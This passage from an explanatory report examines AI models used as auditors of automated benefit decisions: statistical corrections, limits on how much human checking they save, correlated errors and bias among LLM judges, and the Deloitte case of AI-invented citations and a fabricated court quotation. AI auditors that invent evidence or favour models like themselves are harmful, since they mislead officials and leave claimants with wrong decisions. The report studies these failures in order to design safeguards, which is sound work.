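Here *n* is the number of human checks and *N* is the number of cases the AI reads. *V*₁, the variance of the difference between the human and AI results, is 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596. *V*₂, the variance of the AI's own results, is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0596/600 + 0.1056/20,000), or about 2.0 points.

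With the same 600 human checks and no AI, the margin would be about 2.4 points. Officers would need to check roughly 860 cases to reach a 2.0-point margin without the AI, so the AI saves about 260 checks, or 130 hours at half an hour each. Having the AI read two million cases instead of 20,000 would barely reduce the margin, because about 95% of the remaining variance comes from the human sample.

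An inaccurate AI can make the estimate worse than one based on the human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this, at least in large samples, by giving the AI's results less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the best weight is about 0.63, which reduces the margin to about 1.7 points, the same as roughly 1,140 human checks would give without AI.

An older method corrects the AI's results using the share of errors the AI catches and the share of correct decisions it leaves alone. In the example, it would give a margin of about 2.5 points, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples, and that its weighted version is the most efficient for yes-or-no results.

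These calculations require a random sample and officers who decide without seeing the AI's answer. The disagreement rate will look too low and the margin too narrow if officers defer to the AI, or if staff adjust its instructions until it does well on those 600 cases. The method also treats the officers' results as correct, so it cannot fix a mistake in the manual they follow.

### The factor-of-two limit

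Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much human checking any such correction can save. If the AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, 600 human checks can be worth at most 1,200 checks done without the AI, however many cases the AI reads.

The system's accuracy is the share of its decisions that are correct, and the judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct. The theorem assumes that both are right at least half the time, that people check a random sample, and that the estimate is correct on average.

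The saving depends on the correlation between the human and AI results, written *ρ*. The AI can multiply the value of the human checks by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Dorner and colleagues showed that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the system, so the maximum is two.

For example, suppose 10% of decisions are wrong and the AI misjudges 10% of cases. The most useful AI with that error rate would catch every wrong decision and flag as many correct ones by mistake. Half its flags would be wrong, and each human check would be worth at most 1.8 checks made without the AI.

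High agreement with human auditors is therefore weak evidence that an AI saves work. If 10% of decisions are wrong, an AI that never flagged anything would agree with the auditors 90% of the time but save them no work. Matching the overall error rate isn't enough either, because an AI could do that by flagging a random 10% of cases, which would also save no work.

In practice, the savings are often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving when language models judged other models' answers on two standard tests. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The saving was larger when the judge gave a probability instead. They also reviewed earlier studies of prediction-powered inference and found that it rarely increased the effective number of human checks by more than a factor of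 1.5.

Current models are far more capable than the ones in those experiments. But the theorem's limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the system it judges, so progress in AI does not remove it for an agency that uses equally good models to make decisions and to audit them.

### When a stronger model audits a weaker system

An AI auditor can replace more human checking when it makes fewer mistakes than the system it audits. If it makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 2 ÷ *ε*. In the worked example, the AI is wrong about 6% of cases and the system about 10%, so *ε* is 0.6 and the limit is about 3.3. At that limit, 600 human checks would be worth 2,000, but the actual gain is much smaller.

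The table shows what 600 human checks would be worth with different AI auditors, if 10% of the 20,000 decisions are wrong. Errors missed and wrongful flags are shares of all decisions.

| Errors missed | Wrongful flags | AI's total mistakes | Worth of 600 checks, basic method | Worth of 600 checks, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 570 | 1,060 |
| 2% | 4% | 6% | 860 | 1,140 |
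| 1% | 1% | 2% | 2,380 | 2,580 |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 7,010 | 7,290 |

With an AI auditor that had a 2% error rate, the agency could get the original margin of 2.4 points from about 140 human checks instead of 600. But officers would expect to find only about three disagreements in 140 cases, and the AI's true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 6%. An agency should therefore start with a larger sample and reduce it only after several rounds have given similar results.

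*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than human checks alone when the human-checked sample is very small, and it sets a minimum of 15 cases. That minimum is too low for this agency, because 15 cases would contain only one or two wrong decisions on average.

Software that applies fixed rules is a promising candidate for checking by a stronger AI model. The software's mistakes often come from circumstances the programmers left out, such as two salaries arriving in one month, and an AI may be able to recognise these from the file. Checking can also be easier than deciding, for example when the question is only whether a document is missing. But even a very capable model cannot discover that a pensioner listed as dead is alive if it has only that record.

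Better models also remain biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how often AI judges changed their verdict when researchers reordered the answers. A small model did so 32% of the time, and the stronger MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. An agency that switches to a new model needs a new human sample, because a correction calculated for the old model may not fit the new one.

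### Checking cases where the AI is unsure

The limit of two assumes that officers check a simple random sample. They can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) presents a method that is more likely to select cases where the AI is uncertain and relies more on the AI where it is confident.

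This differs from choosing the most suspicious cases. If the AI assigns a 99% probability that a decision is wrong, correcting that decision is urgent, but checking it does little to improve the estimate of the error rate. Checking a decision with a 50% probability of being wrong improves the estimate much more.

Suppose the AI is unsure about 4,000 of the 20,000 cases and confident about the other 16,000. It is wrong about 25% of the unsure cases and 1.25% of the confident ones, which again makes 6% overall. Officers check 300 cases from each group. When they calculate the correction, each checked case represents about 13 cases in the unsure group and about 53 in the confident group. The margin falls from 2.0 points to about 1.6, the same as almost 1,400 ordinary human checks would give.

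In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) use the data to decide how strongly an item's chance of being selected for expert labelling should depend on the AI's uncertainty about it. They tested the method on chest X-rays by comparing how common an enlarged heart was among patients above and below 40. With the method, each expert-labelled X-ray was as informative as up to nearly three chosen at random and used without the AI. An agency could use the method to compare error rates between two groups of claimants, but the gain might be smaller if its AI's uncertainty estimates are less accurate.

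*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate less precise. As with random checks of low-risk cases, officers need to check a reasonable number of the cases the AI is confident about. Otherwise, a single mistake among them could distort the estimate.

### Correcting the decisions themselves

Knowing the error rate precisely does not correct the individual decisions that are wrong. In the worked example, the AI flags 2,400 decisions a week, of which about 1,600 are wrong and 800 are correct, and it misses another 400 wrong decisions. If the agency automatically reversed every flagged decision, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 2,000 to 1,200, but 800 of those would be new mistakes affecting people whose cases had been decided correctly.

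Having officers review each flag would prevent many of those new mistakes. At half an hour each, the 2,400 reviews would take 1,200 hours a week, four times the hours ten officers have. If they instead reviewed 600 of the flagged decisions, they would see about 400 errors, compared with 60 in a random sample of the same size. Officers who corrected half the errors and wrongly changed 5% of correct decisions would reduce the number of wrong decisions by 190, compared with three if they reviewed the random sample.

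If the officers checked 200 decisions at random and 400 flagged ones each week, they would find about 290 errors, and the weighted method would give a margin of about three points.

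## When does AI-assisted auditing compound errors?

AI-assisted auditing compounds errors when the AI auditor makes the same mistakes as the system it audits and the agency treats the auditor's approval as independent confirmation. The auditor and the system can share mistakes because both rely on the same faulty data or legal assumption. Adding a second AI auditor may not help, because two models often fail on the same cases and officials may defer to the auditor as they did to the original system. An AI auditor can also add new errors by inventing evidence.

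### Sharing the system's data or legal assumptions

Suppose software makes 20,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them, or 1,000, wrong. If an AI auditor misses 10% of the errors and the agency corrects the rest, 100 wrong decisions remain, or 0.5% of the total. If the auditor misses 60% of the errors, 600 remain, or 3%.

An otherwise good auditor can miss 60% of errors if it shares a fault with the system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, and 556 of them come from a registry that lists living pensioners as dead. An auditor that reads the same registry misses all 556. If it also misses 10% of the other 444, it misses about 600 of the 1,000. The same thing happens when the system and the auditor both follow a manual that misstates the law. An AI auditor applying Robodebt's manual, for example, would have approved the averaged debts.

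An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. If the agency compares the auditor's results with those of officials who use the same registry, the officials will also accept the 556 wrong decisions. The auditor will then appear to miss only 44 of 444 errors, or 10%.

Even this auditor is better than none, because the agency can correct the 400 errors it finds. But managers may wrongly conclude that nothing else is wrong. If they double the caseload to 40,000 because they trust the audit, and 3% of decisions are still wrong, there will be 1,200 uncorrected errors a week, more than the 1,000 before the audit began. They might also drop the random human checks that could expose the faulty registry.

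### Do different models make different mistakes?

An agency could use a second AI auditor to look for errors the first one missed. If each misses 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%. But their misses may be correlated, meaning that they tend to miss the same errors. If the second misses 70% of what the first missed, 7% of all errors get past both.

| Audit of 1,000 wrong decisions | Errors missed | Wrong decisions left |
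|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 10% | 100 |
| One auditor that shares the system's fault | 60% | 600 |
| Two auditors with independent errors | 1% | 10 |
| Two auditors with correlated errors | 7% | 70 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% by chance. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies.

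The 60% measures how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, not how often one fails where the other has failed, so it is not comparable to the 70% in the example. In a yes-or-no audit, two auditors that are wrong about the same case always give the same answer.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. An AI auditor could understate a benefit system's error rate in the same way.

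Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the correlated example, the two auditors catch the same 87% of the errors and miss the same 7%, so they agree on 94%. Independent auditors would both catch 81% and both miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. The score is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where zero means no more agreement than chance. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

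One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key and gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. The link between similarity and scores weakened but remained after accounting for accuracy. The study notes that this correlation does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

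### Newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in more recent models. They had each model choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs for which the preferred answer was known. To show how much a panel's shared errors reduce its value, they calculated an effective number of independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

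| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small downloadable models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two auditors each missed 10% of errors and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss the same 0.10² + 0.56 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 6%, of errors. That is much closer to the 7% in the example than to the 1% that independent auditors would both miss.

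When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each pair, the correlation between the leading models hardly changed, so differences in difficulty alone don't seem to explain why the models fail together. The cause matters less to an agency than the result, because a mistake in a hard case goes uncorrected if both auditors miss it.

Unanimous verdicts can mislead too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how two sentences relate, such as whether they contradict each other. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in one dataset and were right on 290 of those (90.9%). Unanimous verdicts from independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers were marked correct if they matched the choice of most of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may be defensible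 readings of an ambiguous sentence.

People's errors may overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is a reason to prefer a human second reviewer, but two officials following the same faulty manual would lose much of this advantage.

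### When officials trust the auditor

An official who hears an appeal after an AI audit may see that two computer systems have already reached the same answer. Suppose that, of the 600 people who received wrong decisions that the auditor approved, 200 ask for a review. Officials who examine the evidence afresh might correct 160 of these decisions. If the audit result makes them reluctant to disagree and they correct only 60, the audit leaves 100 more people with a wrong decision.

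The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has suggested training the European Commission's staff to verify AI results. The Ombudsman also wanted working procedures to encourage staff to depart from a system's suggestions in specific situations. Such procedures would help officials who have evidence of their own. In an appeal, the agency could go further by withholding the audit result from the official until they have recorded a view.

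### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its automated system for penalising jobseekers and compare the system's code with legislation and policy. The report cost US$290,000 (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*), or about A$440,000. DEWR published the 237-page report in July 2025.

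Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. He alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list the problems a journalist raised that day. The report cited two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, one on five pages, and a nonexistent law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney. According to the journalist, Deloitte had cited Carney's article to support principles of software design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

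The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte later corrected its summary of Deanna Amato's lawsuit, which had helped end Robodebt's income averaging.

In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained how it had used AI. DEWR had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of Amato's case and to complete and format citations. They gave the software their full source list, but it still produced false references. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

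According to the letter, Deloitte had told DEWR what caused the errors, but DEWR replied that nobody had mentioned AI as the cause. DEWR also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11, more than a fifth of the price, and Deloitte agreed to refund it. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted a full refund.

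Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. The corrected method section disclosed the use of the AI tool to analyse code. DEWR published the new version on 3 October.

Deloitte's position is plausible for findings that came from comparing code with legislation, because removing a citation to a nonexistent book does not change what the code does. Deloitte's main conclusion, that it could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, also fits the Commonwealth Ombudsman's separate finding that the system had unlawfully cancelled payments.

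But a fair conclusion can still rest on bad evidence. Where the report cited an invented work for a claim about the law, readers could not check the claim, and Deloitte needed to find real support for it or withdraw it. The review of the report was not independent of the firm, because Deloitte's chief risk officer directed it. The corrections Deloitte listed covered citations, the case summary, wording and the disclosure of AI use. They give no evidence that anyone repeated the code analysis, where a mistake could have changed the findings.

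Newer models still invent legal sources when they answer from memory. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access. The best scored 90.5% on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provisions or did not exist. In a benefit audit, an invented rule could lead officials to reverse a correct decision.

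### Recording where evaluators use AI

DEWR could not have told from the original report which parts to check for AI errors. The EU has faced a similar problem with outside experts who evaluate applications for funding. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (30 October 2026) announces that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency in these experts' use of AI.

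The case began when a company in Poland complained that experts may have evaluated its proposal unfairly by using outside AI tools. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)* (2026), Anjinho found no grounds to investigate that evaluation, because the agency had explained it clearly and reasonably. She instead opened an inquiry into the rules on evaluators' use of AI and how open the agency was about that use. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* (2026) reports that she asked whether evaluators had to disclose using AI.

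A funder can also ban some uses of AI. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to have AI assess a proposal, or summarise it for them instead of reading it themselves. Reviewers may use AI to polish the language of their reviews if they protect confidential information.

Deloitte's false citations show the limits of distinguishing between polishing and evaluating. Formatting references looks more like polishing, but it changed the evidence in the report. A useful record would therefore include minor tasks, and list the tool, the task and the person who checked the result. It would show a client or auditor where to look for errors, though it would not prevent them.

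### Testing the safeguards

If the auditor uses the same faulty registry as the system being audited, the agency needs evidence from another source, such as a telephone call to a pensioner listed as dead. Before relying on a second database, the agency should find out whether that database copies its records from the registry.

Changing the model does not correct a false record, and may not produce independent judgements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of AI judge. Hossain and colleagues got more independent judgements by mixing leading models with small ones, as the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models made many more mistakes.

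Using two auditors also creates extra work if officials investigate every decision that either one flags. Suppose each wrongly flags 2% of the 19,000 correct decisions, or 380. If their mistakes are independent, adding the second auditor raises the number of false flags to about 750 and finds 90 more real errors. Checking the extra false flags would take about 185 hours at half an hour each. If the second auditor misses 70% of the errors the first missed, it finds only 30 more instead of 90.

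An agency can measure this overlap by giving both auditors the same invented cases, with known errors planted in them. With 200 planted errors, of which each auditor misses 20, both would miss about two of the same errors if their misses were independent, and about 14 if their misses were correlated as in the example.

Some planted errors should involve a conflict with the registry or the manual, with the right answer taken from real-world evidence or the statute. An auditor might catch 90 of 100 arithmetic mistakes and none of 100 false death records. Averaging the two results would give a catch rate of 45% and hide the failure on death records.

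Officials who review only the decisions an AI auditor flags never see the errors it misses. They can estimate roughly how many it misses by also checking a random sample of the decisions it approved. Checking 300 of these takes 150 hours at half an hour each. The officials should find one or two errors if the auditor misses 10% of all errors, and about nine if it misses 60%.

The agency could investigate the auditor whenever officials find five or more errors among the 300. That rule would have about a 95% chance of catching the auditor that misses 60% of errors, and only about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about the better auditor. When the registry is wrong, officials can recognise the errors only by contacting the person or checking an independent record, which may take more than half an hour.

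This safeguard is the most likely of the four to expose an unexpected fault. It also gives the agency the correct answers needed to measure errors that the system and the auditor share. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against such answers, because a judge that works well on one model may be too lenient with another.

Every error the auditor reports should come with the exact passage of law, the record and the calculation behind it. Software without a language model can check that a cited provision exists and that a quotation appears word for word in the judgment. Those checks would have caught Deloitte's invented books and fabricated quotation. Someone still has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim, as the use of Carney's article shows. For a report that cites 150 works, this would take 25 hours at ten minutes per work.

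Even when the AI auditor approves a decision, it should list the rules it applied and the records it used. If every approval of a cancellation for a reported death relies on the registry entry that the original system used, officials can see that the audits have added no new evidence that these people are dead.
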